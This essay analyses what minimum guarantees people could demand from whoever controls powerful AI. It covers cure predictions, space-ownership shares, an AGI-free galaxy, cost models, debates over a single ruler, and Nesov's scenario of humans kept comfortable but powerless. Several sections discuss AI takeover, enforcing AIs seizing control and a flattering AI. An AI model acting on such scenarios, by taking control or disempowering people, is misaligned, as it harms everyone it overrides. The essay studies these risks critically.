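Cancer is the easiest disease to define a target for. AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker*, a website that scores the essay's predictions every week, lists a cut of at least 95% in both deaths and new cases. The age-adjusted cancer death rate in the United States was about 142 per 100,000 people in 2023, so a 95% cut would lower it to about 7. The rate had taken three decades to fall by a third. "Better treatment of most other ailments" is much harder to hold anyone to, because a slightly better inhaler would count as better treatment.

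Amodei's predicted dates have barely changed since 2024, but the condition attached to them has become less prominent. He originally thought that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, or much later. If it arrived that early, he expected the advances within 7 to 12 years of October 2024, or between late 2031 and late 2036. The News International's *Anthropic’s CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026) reported in August that he expected AI to help cure most diseases within 5 to 10 years, almost exactly the same dates. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reported the same range in September.

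In November, Amodei went further in a video for investors before Anthropic's stock market listing. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) notes that the timeline in his 2024 essay depended on powerful AI arriving, and that the essay had different goals for each condition. The new claim is easier to check because its deadline doesn't depend on when powerful AI arrives. It is also a stronger claim, and medical experts cited by TechSpot think long trials rule out complete cures within ten years.

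Transformer's 2026 article *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* explains why the trials take so long. Doctors have to wait five years to learn whether a treatment keeps patients in remission for five years. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, notes that a drug with better odds of working takes just as long to prove effective. A lack of data is another obstacle. DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of proteins because biologists had built a huge, clean database of them, but no such database exists for cancer, which is more than 200 different diseases. When the article was published, no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market.

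In his 2024 essay, Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks very effective drugs could take about a year from start to finish. His argument is most convincing for infections, where a trial can show within months who fell ill. It is less convincing for cancer, where a five-year trial that began in late 2031 would report results at the end of Amodei's window. A trial of a drug against ageing could take decades unless scientists found a reliable early sign that it worked.

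The third term, who gets the cures, matters most for a floor. Amodei writes that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI did little for the developing world. He suggests aiming for poorer countries to be substantially healthier, 5 to 10 years after powerful AI, than rich countries are today, even if they still lag behind. Like a fixed sum of money, this goal has the weakness that it doesn't rise with progress. If people in rich countries lived to 150 and people in poor countries to 90, the goal would be met despite a 60-year gap. A promise that everyone will get any treatment within, say, two years of the controller's own circle getting it would rise with progress, as a share of output does.

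The delivery of health care may also lag behind the invention of new treatments. On November 30, 2026, AI Progress Tracker scored the prediction about distributing health care at 10 out of 100, compared with 20 for cancer treatment and 31 for infectious disease. The scores are the site's own judgement, so the differences are only suggestive.

Amodei wrote on social media in 2026 that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. "That is totally on us," he added, but he did not say what the companies would owe anyone if they continued to fail. Blame for that failure could also fall on others, since Amodei's own list of obstacles includes corruption, weak institutions, slow regulators and patients who distrust effective treatments. He also describes the essay as an attempt to lay out a "dream" and give people something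 inspiring to fight for, rather than as a commitment (Amodei, 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*).

A floor that demands "cures for disease" would be better written as a guarantee of effort and access. Nobody can guarantee a discovery, because biology might turn out to be harder than expected. But a controller could promise to devote a fixed share of its computing power to medicine, and to supply every resulting treatment to everyone within a stated time. If it broke either promise, it would clearly be at fault.

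### Tradeable rights to space

Nobody owns the resources of space yet. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann from about 2017, proposes dividing them once into equal, tradeable shares for everyone alive. The engineer Eric Drexler described the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, where he called it Inheritance Day.

As with basic capital, the aim is for people to own something that still earns an income when their labour no longer does. Peterson and colleagues expect that once the economy no longer needs human skill, it will grow extraordinarily fast and pay very high returns, so even a modest stake might support its owner.

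Governments could create these stakes by taxing existing owners, but those owners would resist, whereas unclaimed resources have no owners to object. Peterson and colleagues also prefer a single distribution because repeated ones could look like a reward for having many children. After Inheritance Day, parents would provide for later generations out of their own shares. The traditional alternative is homesteading, which gives land to the first person to occupy and develop it. Peterson and colleagues consider homesteading wasteful because rivals spend resources racing to the land.

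Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) warns that the likely default is something like homesteading, or "seizers keepers", where whichever country or company grabs resources first holds them indefinitely. The Sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country that captured much of it could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. The Outer Space Treaty is unclear about which private uses of space it forbids. Forethought expects that settlement may begin only a few years after people realise it is near, which would leave little time to arrange an Inheritance Day.

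Equal shares are hard to define. One star system may have useful planets and another may not, and people will disagree about what either is worth. Two people can divide a cake fairly if one cuts and the other chooses, but Peterson and colleagues consider the division of space among billions of people an unsolved problem. They suggest Poland's privatisation after communism as a model. The government put shares in state enterprises into competing investment funds, and 27 million people received vouchers for the funds. If one fund owned all of space, people could hold equal shares in it without agreeing on what each star system was worth. However, the fund's managers would decide what happened to the stars, and anyone who wanted a particular star would have to buy it from them.

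The biggest danger is that people sell their shares before they know what the shares are worth. Suppose a share will be worth $1 million if people settle space and nothing if they don't. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 values it at $100. A company whose AI estimates the chance at one half values it at $500,000. Both would gladly trade at $200, and at that price the company could buy every share on Earth for $1.6 trillion, a little over 1% of a year's world output. A controller has no serious competitors to bid the price up.

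Peterson and colleagues cite the Coase theorem, which holds that if ownership is clear and trading costs nothing, people will trade until resources are used efficiently, whoever owned them at first. Efficient here means that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. A world in which one company had bought all of space for $200 per person could meet that condition, so the theorem offers little reassurance to the people who sold. It does not address whether everyone ends up with enough, which is what a floor is meant to ensure.

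Peterson and colleagues see this danger and propose releasing the shares gradually. People would receive some tradable shares at once, while a trust would hold most of the rest and release them over time, much as rich parents arrange for young children. Suppose each person is due 100 units worth $1 each, and the price rises by 30% a year as people learn what space is worth. Someone who sold everything on the first day would get $100. If a trust instead released 5 units a year for 20 years, and the same person sold each batch on arrival, they would get about $3,150.

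The trust would have to stop people from borrowing against future batches, or lenders could buy the whole inheritance on the first day. Even then, a person who sold every batch would have no shares left after 20 years. Like basic capital, a floor would therefore need a ban on selling, at least for part of the inheritance.

Inheritance Day also leaves out everyone born after it. A child born the next morning would depend on whatever its parents had kept. Forethought asks whether future generations and digital people should have shares too, what should happen to the shares of people who don't care about distant stars, and whether owners may use their resources to create beings that suffer. It has no firm answers, so it favours temporary rules that lapse unless governments renew them. The founders of Intelsat, the first global satellite network, began with interim agreements and started negotiating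 permanent ones five years later, which helped bring in countries other than the United States.

Drexler wanted "genuine, permanent, transferable ownership" rather than renewable rights. Permanent rights are worth more to their owners, but they also make any mistake in the first division permanent. Someone who sold a renewable right too cheaply would lose only the years until the next renewal. But whoever controlled renewals would have a regular opportunity to refuse them.

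### A galaxy without AI

Some people would give up medical progress to slow AI down. Emma Pierson, an AI professor whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, she says she would still wait longer for a cure if that let people approach the new world more carefully. Even a generous list of cures and payments doesn't include the caution she is asking for.

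A LessWrong note, *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, proposes a more radical guarantee, that everyone now alive should be able to choose to live in a world without AGI. "Fooming" is slang for an AI rapidly improving itself. The author, who posts as KH, thinks that nobody should start such a process and that it would very probably end with humanity losing control, but asks anyone who starts one anyway to offer people this choice.

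KH sets out the terms in some detail:

- One galaxy would have a permanent ban on AGI, except for the minimum needed to enforce the ban.
- Nothing from the rest of the universe could affect the galaxy, and its inhabitants probably couldn't see what happened elsewhere.
- People who chose to go would wake up on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible, with working institutions despite all the people who stayed behind.
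- Nobody could manipulate the choice. If an AI had already influenced someone, it should undo the influence as far as possible and ideally put the question to the person as they were before AGI.

The expansion of the universe might provide the isolation. If the galaxy were far enough away, light from any other civilisation would never reach it. The settlers might have to spend a very long time in frozen sleep before they arrived.

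Outsiders could not intervene for any reason, even if the inhabitants wasted their resources, became fascist, ran a vast torture operation or were about to kill themselves with an engineered disease. The enforcing AI would stop the inhabitants only from building AGI. It would probably have to stay ahead of their own abilities forever, so it would be extremely capable. KH uses "AGI-free" to mean that AI plays no other part in human life.

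The proposal leaves open what counts as AGI. For example, people might add devices to their brains until the devices did most of the thinking, or copy a human mind into a computer. KH would like humans to be able to become vastly more intelligent, slowly and carefully, but doubts that anyone can write a rule in advance that permits this and still bans AI. The AI enforcing the ban would have to interpret it.

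KH also considers several variants. The ban could last for only 100 or 1,000 years. A shorter ban would be easier to define and would let people return to the question later. A person could split into two copies, one in each world. The size of the AI-free world could depend on how many people chose it, or there could be many galaxies with different rules. AI could also provide a few services, such as making death optional, supplying textbooks and new technologies, or protecting a democratic system. But each of these services would change human life a great deal, and KH calls for giving people time to think before any such change.

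All this rests on KH's claim that each living person should control at least one part in (1,000 × world population) of everything accessible, and that any self-improvement process that gives people less has "massively failed". With 8 billion people, that is one part in 8 trillion each. Together they would hold 0.1% of the total, leaving the rest for other purposes. KH estimates about ten reachable galaxies per person, so each person would control a hundredth of a galaxy, and 100 people could pool their shares to get a whole one. On the lower estimate of 4 billion reachable galaxies, a whole galaxy would take about 2,000 people's shares.

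KH's strongest argument for the proposal is that it gives people a concrete test of their optimism. Someone who expects a self-improving AI to be wonderful for humanity should also expect it to be able to leave one galaxy alone. If it is hard to believe that an AI would keep such a promise for trillions of years, it should also be hard to believe in the wonderful future. This challenge works even if nobody wants to move. It is weaker against people who would accept other happy or satisfied beings replacing humans. KH rejects that view but does not argue against it in the note.

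The note also responds to the objections that keeping everyone else out would take too many resources and that the enforcing AIs would develop interests of their own and take over the galaxy. KH replies that both fears are hard to reconcile with the belief that a self-improving AI would be great for people. Two other objections are that trying to preserve this option would barely improve the odds of a good outcome, and that an AI able to provide it would probably provide something better. KH accepts the first and probably the second, but still recommends the goal because it makes people think more seriously about the risks.

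One reader objects that humanity might split into a million or a billion galaxies, each with a different amount of AI, and lose its unity. The reader agrees that people need protection from having to deal with AI, but would prefer something between perfect isolation and dragging everyone "kicking and screaming into the future". A region of Earth with little or no AI would be closer to this, because families could visit one another and people could change their minds. But its residents would remain within the controller's reach.

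Children are a more serious difficulty. The proposal gives everyone now alive a choice, but children born in the AI-free galaxy would not have chosen to live there, and the isolation would prevent them from leaving. Some would die of diseases that people elsewhere could cure. A ban that ended after 100 years would shorten this problem but not remove it.

Letting people opt out also requires changing the definition of a floor. Under the earlier test, one person who gave up AI-made medicine to live without AI would make the whole offer fail. The test should therefore be whether each person had the option of receiving every minimum, which works only if the choice is free.

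Amodei, by contrast, calls people's refusal of beneficial technology "the 'opt out' problem". He expects it to fade over time and thinks AI can help it fade faster. If AI does this by showing sceptics that a vaccine works, few people would object. But a controller that treated every refusal as a problem to solve would offer a different freedom from the one KH wants.

### Measuring, sharing and taking back

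Guaranteeing a good is most useful if people can tell whether they have received it, everyone can have it at the same time, and the giver can't easily withdraw it. The goods differ widely in how well they meet these conditions.

| Good | Can people measure it? | Can everyone have it at once? | Can the controller take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-time cure | Yes, by counting cases and deaths | Yes, once supply catches up | Not from people it has already cured |
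| Lifelong treatment, such as a drug against ageing | Only slowly | Yes, once supply catches up | Yes, by stopping the supply |
| Rights to space | The number of units, but not their value | The rights, but not the resources | Yes, by ignoring the rights |
| A galaxy without AI | Barely | The option, yes | Not from outside, if the isolation works |

A guaranteed lifespan of 150 years would be very slow to check, because a person who is 40 now wouldn't reach that age for another 110 years. Statisticians could make estimates sooner from falling death rates, but nobody has lived to 130, so they would have to guess the death rates for the last decades. In the AI-free galaxy, the inhabitants could not confirm that the enforcing AI was doing nothing else, because it would be more capable than they were. Outsiders couldn't check either, because the isolation that protects the galaxy would also prevent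 them from observing it.

Health is the easiest of these goods to share because knowledge of a cure can spread to everyone without running out, though the factories, clinics and trust needed to deliver it take longer to build. Everyone could receive rights to space on the same day, but the distant galaxies those rights cover are millions of years away or more, even at the speed of light. Until someone can reach them, the rights are worth only what a buyer will pay. The AI-free galaxy has plenty of room. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds work on AI risk, calculates in a talk that Peterson and colleagues quote that one galaxy would provide about 50 star systems for every person alive. But it could have too few people to run hospitals, universities and markets.

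A controller can't take back a cure, but even a lasting gain in health needs upkeep. AI Progress Tracker links to a November 2026 United Nations report that the United States, Mexico and Bolivia had lost their measles elimination status, even as deaths from the disease reached a historic low. A treatment that people must take every year for life is much less secure, since a controller could threaten to withhold it from anyone who disobeyed. A floor should therefore guarantee cures rather than lifelong treatments where both exist, and include the knowledge and equipment to make the treatments elsewhere.

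Rights to space protect people only as long as the strongest party is willing to respect them. The AI-free galaxy would be far more secure against outsiders, because nobody could reach it to take it back once cosmic expansion had cut it off. But the enforcing AI would be inside, so the people who had moved there to escape advanced AI would still be bound by the decisions of one that nobody could overrule.

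## What would a floor cost the controller, and would goodwill provide it anyway?

A controller who could ignore property rights and cut off medicine might still choose to be generous, especially if generosity cost next to nothing. It would cost more than that in the first years of rapid growth, although many people on both sides of the debate assume otherwise. In later years it probably would cost next to nothing, so the date of payment matters as much as the amount.

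### $100,000 a year for everyone

Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) uses International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts to put world output in 2026 at just over $128 trillion. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives the United Nations projection of 8.3 billion people in July. An equal split would be about $15,400 each. Paying everyone $100,000 a year would cost $830 trillion, about six and a half times world output, so no controller could do it today, however kind. A dollar buys more in poor countries than in rich ones. The tables in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* adjust for this, which raises 2026 output to $222.8 trillion, but the payments would still cost 3.7 times that amount.

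Now suppose output grows by 30% a year, as in the earlier comparison of a fixed sum with a share, while prices and population stay constant.

| Years of growth | World output | Cost of $100,000 each, as part of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $128 trillion | 650% |
| 5 | $475 trillion | 175% |
| 10 | $1,760 trillion | 47% |
| 15 | $6,550 trillion | 13% |
| 20 | $24,300 trillion | 3.4% |
| 25 | $90,300 trillion | 0.9% |

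If *C* is the yearly cost, *Y* is today's output and *r* is its yearly growth rate, the cost falls to 1% of output after ln(100*C*/*Y*) / ln(1 + *r*) years. That takes 24.7 years at 30% growth, a little over 9 years if output doubles every year, and 212 years at 3.1%, the IMF's growth forecast for 2026 as reported in Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026).

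A generous income is therefore expensive at first, when a controller may still have rivals to beat and machines to build. Even in year 25, the payments would take 9% of the controller's income if it received a tenth of world output, and would take 0.9% only if it received all of it.

### A sliver of sunlight and a few million stars

Keeping people alive looks like a much smaller sacrifice when measured in energy. Sunlight spreads evenly over a sphere whose radius *d* is Earth's distance from the Sun, and Earth blocks a disc of radius *R*. The fraction Earth catches is π*R*² out of 4π*d*², or (*R*/2*d*)². With *R* at 6,371 km and *d* at 149.6 million km, that is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion, equivalent to 45 cents out of $1 billion. A controller that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave Earth all its light and lose less than a billionth of the Sun's energy.

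Besides giving up some sunlight, the controller would have to leave Earth's rock and metal alone and keep the waste heat of its machines from warming the planet.

The figures are most lopsided for stars. In proposing an AGI-free world, KH claimed a thousandth of an equal share for each living person. Each would get between 125,000 and 12.5 million stars, and the controller would keep 99.9% of the total. But nobody could reach those stars during the expensive early years.

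### What a low price implies

Some people conclude from these numbers that a floor is unnecessary, because a controller with the slightest goodwill would provide more than anyone would dare to list. Others draw the opposite conclusion, that even a very generous offer is very weak evidence that the controller is treating people fairly.

A simple model supports both. Suppose a controller gives a weight *w* to everyone else's welfare and 1 − *w* to its own, and each doubling of resources is worth the same to either side. It then gives away the share *g* that maximises (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *g*) + *w* ln *g*, which is *g* = *w*. A controller that gives everyone else's welfare a weight of only 1% therefore gives away 1% of everything, which in year 25 comes to about $109,000 per person.

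The offer of $100,000 could also come from controllers who care about others to very different degrees. In year 10, it would take a controller with a *w* of 47%, who cares almost as much about everyone else as about itself. In year 25, a *w* of 0.9% would be enough. Recipients who compared the money only with their old wages would be equally grateful to both. They could tell the two apart only by asking what fraction of the total they were getting. So if floors are cheap, a fixed sum becomes less useful as a test and a guaranteed share becomes more useful.

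The optimistic conclusion could fail because the model assumes that the controller gets less and less out of each additional galaxy. That is surely true of a person who wants palaces and yachts, but a controller with a different aim, such as filling the universe with as much computation as possible, could always use more matter. If the last galaxy is worth as much as the first to the controller, and the controller values other people's resources in the same way, it gives nothing for any *w* below one half. Even a tiny fraction of the total can be worth more to the controller in some other use than as a gift.

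### One generous winner

In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander makes fun of the fear, popular in Silicon Valley, that anyone who isn't rich when AI takes over most work will be stuck in a "permanent underclass". Alexander notes that the people who worry about this are mostly well off already. He sees only "a tiny shoreline of possibilities that end in oligarch capture" between an ocean of futures in which everyone dies and a continent of unlimited plenty.

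Even there, Alexander tells readers they will be fine, because Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. At worst, Alexander says, they will own a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. On Jaan Tallinn's figure of 50 star systems per person in a single galaxy, a tenth of one galaxy would be enough to give each person five star systems, and probably many moons.

The post is a joke, but it seriously aims to persuade well-paid people to stop chasing money and do something that future historians will admire. Its model is St Veronica, whom Christians have honoured for centuries because, according to legend, she gave Jesus a cloth to wipe his face. The post relies on a claim that many people make in earnest, that one generous winner is enough, though it isn't a theory of how wealth will be distributed.

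Readers of the blog pointed out that Amodei might break his pledge or might not be among the winners. Others answered that the donor could be someone else, since more than 200 billionaires have signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half their wealth. They thought even a selfish billionaire would be tempted by the status of having given everyone a moon. A reader who had spent a career working with charities replied that rich donors are mostly sincere but solve narrow problems, such as a shortage of mosquito nets, and never raise living standards across most of a country.

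That record is weak evidence against future generosity, because today's rich can't afford to give much more. A person with $200 billion who gave it all away could pay everyone on Earth about $24, once. But the argument that it takes only one donor is strongest when there are many winners, each secure in what they own, and weaker when a single controller is the only possible donor.

*on owning galaxies*, a reply to this way of thinking, doubts that property rights would survive superintelligence at all, and attributes the belief that company shares will buy galaxies to "a huge lack of imagination". One of Alexander's readers argued that if the present political order lasts, citizens can vote themselves an income, and if it doesn't, there is no reason to expect anyone to respect property either. The moon requires owners to keep their rights while voters lose their influence, which would happen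 only in a narrow range of futures. But a controller doesn't need anyone to respect its property, because nobody can take it away. One party could therefore decide what everyone gets in more futures than Alexander's joke covers.

### Seth Herd and cousin_it on a single ruler

Two writers on LessWrong, Seth Herd and the pseudonymous cousin_it, debated in 2026 what would happen if a powerful AI obeyed one person or a few. They exchanged drafts privately for about ten rounds, until neither wanted further changes. Both would rather that nobody built such an AI, or that it followed human values instead of orders. Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under a single ruler at 90% to 99%, while cousin_it expects terrible results. Herd describes his figure as a rough estimate on a question that hardly anyone has studied.

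cousin_it's case begins with history, in which subjects usually fared worse the more absolute their ruler's power was. King Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time, so his character can't explain the difference. His power over them can. Herd replies that Leopold wanted rubber. Russian nobles likewise squeezed their serfs hardest when they faced ruin, and many of the worst famines under dictators came from incompetence and false reports. In one Soviet case, a regional party chief promised to triple meat production and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled it for years. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would need nobody's labour and would know the facts.

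This answer works well for the Congo but less well for cousin_it's second example, the Native Americans. The early United States didn't need their labour, but that didn't protect them, because it wanted their land. Herd says a ruler with superintelligence wouldn't need to mistreat people to get resources, unless failing to give them equal shares of the galaxies counts as mistreatment. That is a large exception, because people who lost their shares would get less than they were due, even if they lived very well.

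They also disagree about whether people would be the ones to benefit. cousin_it grants that a ruler might be rich enough to spare something for his favourite creatures, but asks why those should be us. The ruler could design new ones, or keep some people and discard the rest. Herd thinks most people wish others more good than ill, and that even those who give little to strangers rarely give nothing. He also asks how many galaxies one person can enjoy. Herd's point makes some generosity likely, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone will benefit, which a floor requires.

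Herd's most original claim is that secure power "purifies". He argues that past rulers lived in fear, since losing power could mean torture and death for them and their families, and that the struggle for power made them worse. In his view, a ruler with no rivals left and an honest adviser would have no need to be cruel, and would become a better person over decades or centuries. cousin_it answers that rulers want advisers who agree with them, and that a flattering AI would let a ruler drift into a private world where other people seem less and less real. Herd thinks a superintelligence would flatter only if asked, and that the ruler would remember asking. But he concedes in a footnote that leaders tend to gather flatterers and may well ask for flattery.

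One reader compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets every wish from an AI and faces difficulties only when they ask for them. Such a child probably wouldn't grow into the best version of itself. Nobody has ever held secure and absolute power, so Herd has to rely on indirect evidence from psychology and the reader on an analogy, and neither shows conclusively how a ruler would change over centuries.

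cousin_it thinks even a kind ruler might be dangerous, because he could force his religion or ideology on everyone. Herd expects basically good people to allow free speech and, after long reflection, to settle on something like letting everyone live as they choose, with a large reserve for the ruler's own projects. He jokes that people might have to celebrate a weekly "Samday" for a decade or a millennium. The reader who compared the ruler to a three-year-old thought Herd's expectation resembled a Christian's confidence that anyone who reflects long enough will turn to God.

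The disagreement about competition matters most for the cost of a floor. cousin_it argues that if several rulers compete, those who spend on ordinary people will fall behind those who don't. This disadvantage would be severe early on and very small later, if growth is proportional to what a ruler reinvests and full reinvestment yields 30% a year. In year 10, paying $100,000 each would take 47% of output and lower growth to about 16%, so a rival who gave nothing would pull 12% ahead in a single year. Once the payments took only 1% of output, growth would be 29.7%, and a rival starting at the same size would need 300 years to become twice as large.

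Herd agrees that competition brings out the worst in rulers, and concludes that one ruler is safer than many. He also argues that giving everyone a very powerful AI would let the most vicious people invent new weapons, and that stopping them all would take surveillance so complete that whoever ran it would hold absolute power anyway. cousin_it replies that defences improve along with weapons, so if someone makes a virus in a basement, someone else's AI can find the cure. Herd answers that defence would have to win in every field, because one failure could be disastrous.

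In the comments under the debate, cousin_it argued that history shows a fairly low limit on how good people are, since so much easily preventable homelessness remains. Herd replied that even 1% of a fast-growing economy would give people more than they have ever had, and cousin_it answered only that his statement had already dealt with that argument. Homelessness is the best evidence in the exchange against relying on goodwill even when helping costs little, because society can already afford to help. Herd could still object that taxpayers compete with one another for money and status, while his ruler would not. But his forecast is mainly about where a ruler ends up after long reflection. He accepts that the years before could be rough, and if the ruler took a century to improve, someone who is 60 when the transition begins would probably die first.

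### What people give when nobody makes them

Economists test unforced generosity with the dictator game, in which an experimenter gives one player, the dictator, some money and lets that player decide how much to hand to another, who has no say. (In the related ultimatum game, the other player can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything.) A purely selfish dictator gives nothing.

Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis combined 129 papers covering more than 41,000 individual dictator games. On average, dictators gave away 28% of the money. About 36% gave nothing, 17% split it equally and 5% gave everything. Those who gave anything therefore gave about 44% on average. FORRT's *Dictator games* records that Zhang and Ortmann rechecked the analysis in 2014 and found it robust with one exception. Engel found no significant difference when dictators could take money from the other player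 as well as give it, but Zhang and Ortmann did. People tend to give less when they could also take.

The average result favours Herd, since everyone would receive well over $100,000 by year 25 if a controller gave away even a tenth of what the average dictator does. But the average is the wrong number to use when one person decides for the whole world. If the controller were a random player from these experiments, there would be a 36% chance that everyone else got nothing, which is hard to square with Herd's view that people rarely give exactly zero. A controller would also always have the option of taking from others.

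Dictator games are weak evidence about a controller for several other reasons:

- The sums are usually small. Some experiments have used amounts of up to about $10,000, and studies of whether the stakes change behaviour have produced no clear common result. None comes anywhere near the stakes of the transition.
- Giving away 28% costs the dictator 28%. No player had the choice of making billions of people rich for 1%, so the games may understate what a controller would give.
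- The dictator knows that an experimenter has set up the situation. When researchers made the choices fully anonymous, giving fell by about half, and when dictators could identify the recipient and learn something about them, it rose to about half the money. A controller would know almost none of the 8.3 billion people who depended on it.
- The players are mostly ordinary volunteers. A controller would probably have won a long contest for power, which may favour ruthless people.
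- A game lasts minutes. It can't show what decades of security do to a person, which is the heart of Herd's argument.

The dictator games show that goodwill varies a great deal between people in the same position. The dictators faced no punishment and had no rivals, but they still gave anywhere from nothing to everything.

### Comfortable and powerless under an AI

If the controller is an AI, experiments on human generosity apply only indirectly, through whatever the AI has absorbed from people. Vladimir Nesov, who wrote *Permanent disempowerment is the baseline*, thinks that may be enough to keep humans comfortable, but not to give them a real share of the future. In a reply to readers, he gave humanity about a 2% chance of getting a significant part of the cosmic endowment and a 20% chance of extinction. He put nearly all of the remaining probability on humans living pleasant lives without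 power.

He reasons from how people treat animals. Farm animals suffer because people want something from them, and wild species die out mostly when people would have to give up a lot to save them. A superintelligence, he argues, would want nothing that humans could make, so it would have no reason to mistreat them for gain. Once it was too strong to fear them, keeping them would take only some matter and computing power. Within whatever it set aside, it could make their lives as good as physics allowed with few extra resources, because it would already have the technology.

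All this requires the AI to care about humans a little. Nesov thinks training on human writing might produce at least the concern that people would feel for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which they wouldn't let die out if they could save it safely and with few resources. Nesov's AI wouldn't give humans a large share of matter and energy, the only things that are scarce for a superintelligence, but it would be generous with everything else.

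One reader called this balance very fragile, because people would die out if the AI valued them slightly less and share power if it valued them slightly more. The danger is real if the AI finds every additional star as useful as the last, since a small change in its values could then reduce its gift to nothing. If additional stars matter less and less to it, the gift would shrink gradually instead.

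Another reader repeated an analogy from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Leaving Earth its sunlight would take about the same share of a superintelligence's resources as a couple of dollars takes of a billionaire's, yet billionaires don't send you a couple of dollars. Nesov answered that billionaires face far too many such claims to meet them all, while humanity is a single, conspicuous cause. He is right that a billionaire couldn't meet them all. If a billionaire gave every person on Earth the same fraction of their fortune that Earth receives of the Sun's light, the gifts would total almost four times the fortune, whereas that fraction of sunlight serves everybody at once. But the reader reasonably responded that all of humanity might matter no more to a superintelligence than one stranger does to a billionaire. Nesov accepted that needing so small a share helps only if the AI cares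 enough about humanity.

Preserving humanity with the fewest resources might be bad for the people now alive. Nesov suggests that an AI in a hurry to use Earth's materials could store everyone digitally and rebuild them later. An AI that wanted to use even fewer resources could let everyone now alive die and recreate humanity from genetic data and the internet. Humanity would survive, but the outcome would fall below any floor that covers each living person.

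Nesov also objects to comparing the AI's offer with present living standards, because humanity could instead delay superintelligence, perhaps by 1,000 years, until it knew how to build one that shared its interests. He estimates that the expansion of the universe puts one more galaxy out of reach every few years. Humanity would therefore lose a few hundred of 4 billion galaxies by waiting 1,000 years, whereas it could lose almost all of them by accepting the AI's offer.

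The wait would be much harder on people now alive, who would die before it ended. Nesov points out that they could have their bodies frozen in the hope that future technology will revive them. Few people arrange this, which he takes as a sign that few care as much about living longer as they claim. One reader had decided against it because they believed it almost certainly wouldn't work.

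## How high should the floor be?

How high the floor should be depends on what people compare a future with. The minimum could be a life better than today's, a life better than people would have had without superintelligence, enough for a good life, or a fair share of what is possible. A pleasant but powerless life under an AI can meet some of these standards and fail others, so whether it is acceptable depends on which standard people use.

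### One offer, four standards

Suppose a controller promises everyone $40,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, and medical care that keeps them healthy until about 80. One recipient is a baby born today into a family with the world's average income of about $15,400 per person. World output then grows by 30% a year, as in the earlier examples.

| Standard | Comparison | Verdict on the baby's offer |
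|---|---|---|
| Better than today | $15,400 a year | Passes |
| Better than without superintelligence | A lifetime income of $3.0 million or $4.9 million, depending on the forecast | $3.2 million passes on one forecast and fails on the other |
| Enough for a good life | A secure income and a long, healthy life | Passes, if 80 years are enough |
| A fair share of what is possible | An equal split of output, about $10.9 million a year by year 25 | Fails, at 0.4% of an equal share |

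Today's living standards are the easiest baseline to check, because people know what they have now. But a promise to leave each person better off than today would guarantee the most to those who already have the most. A lawyer who earns $200,000 would have to be guaranteed 200 times as much as a farmer who lives on $1,000. A uniform guarantee of $40,000 would leave the lawyer worse off than today if AI took over legal work, so it would not ensure that everybody gains.

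Nobody will ever observe the world without superintelligence, so that comparison relies on a forecast. The controller would pay the child $3.2 million over 80 years. Without superintelligence, the child would receive about $3.0 million over the same period if average incomes grew by 2% a year, and about $4.9 million if they grew by 3%. A controller could make its offer look better just by forecasting slow growth.

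A fair share can be smaller than an equal one. KH, who proposed the AI-free galaxy, asked for only a thousandth of an equal share for each living person. If that standard were applied to output, a $40,000 floor would meet it in year 25 but fall just short by year 30.

### Life without superintelligence is not safe either

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that developing superintelligence and going without it are both risky. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and technologies other than AI may become more dangerous. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will.

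In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at launch, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* must be below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the condition becomes (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit drops to 33%.

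How much risk is worth taking therefore depends on what people would get afterwards. Imagine someone with 40 years left to live who accepts a 50% risk of death in the hope of living for 1,400 years. If the controller then kept rejuvenation for its own circle and gave everyone else 20 extra years, the gamble would have reduced that person's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 30. This is a reason to settle the floor before agreeing to the risk.

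Bostrom doesn't present the 97% limit as policy advice. His calculation leaves out future generations and values every extra year of life equally, although he notes that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. When he allows for this kind of caution, the best delays in his models are somewhat longer. In many cases, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. The alternative to an offer might therefore be a later and safer version of the same technology, as Nesov also argued, though the wait in Bostrom's models would be far shorter than 1,000 years.

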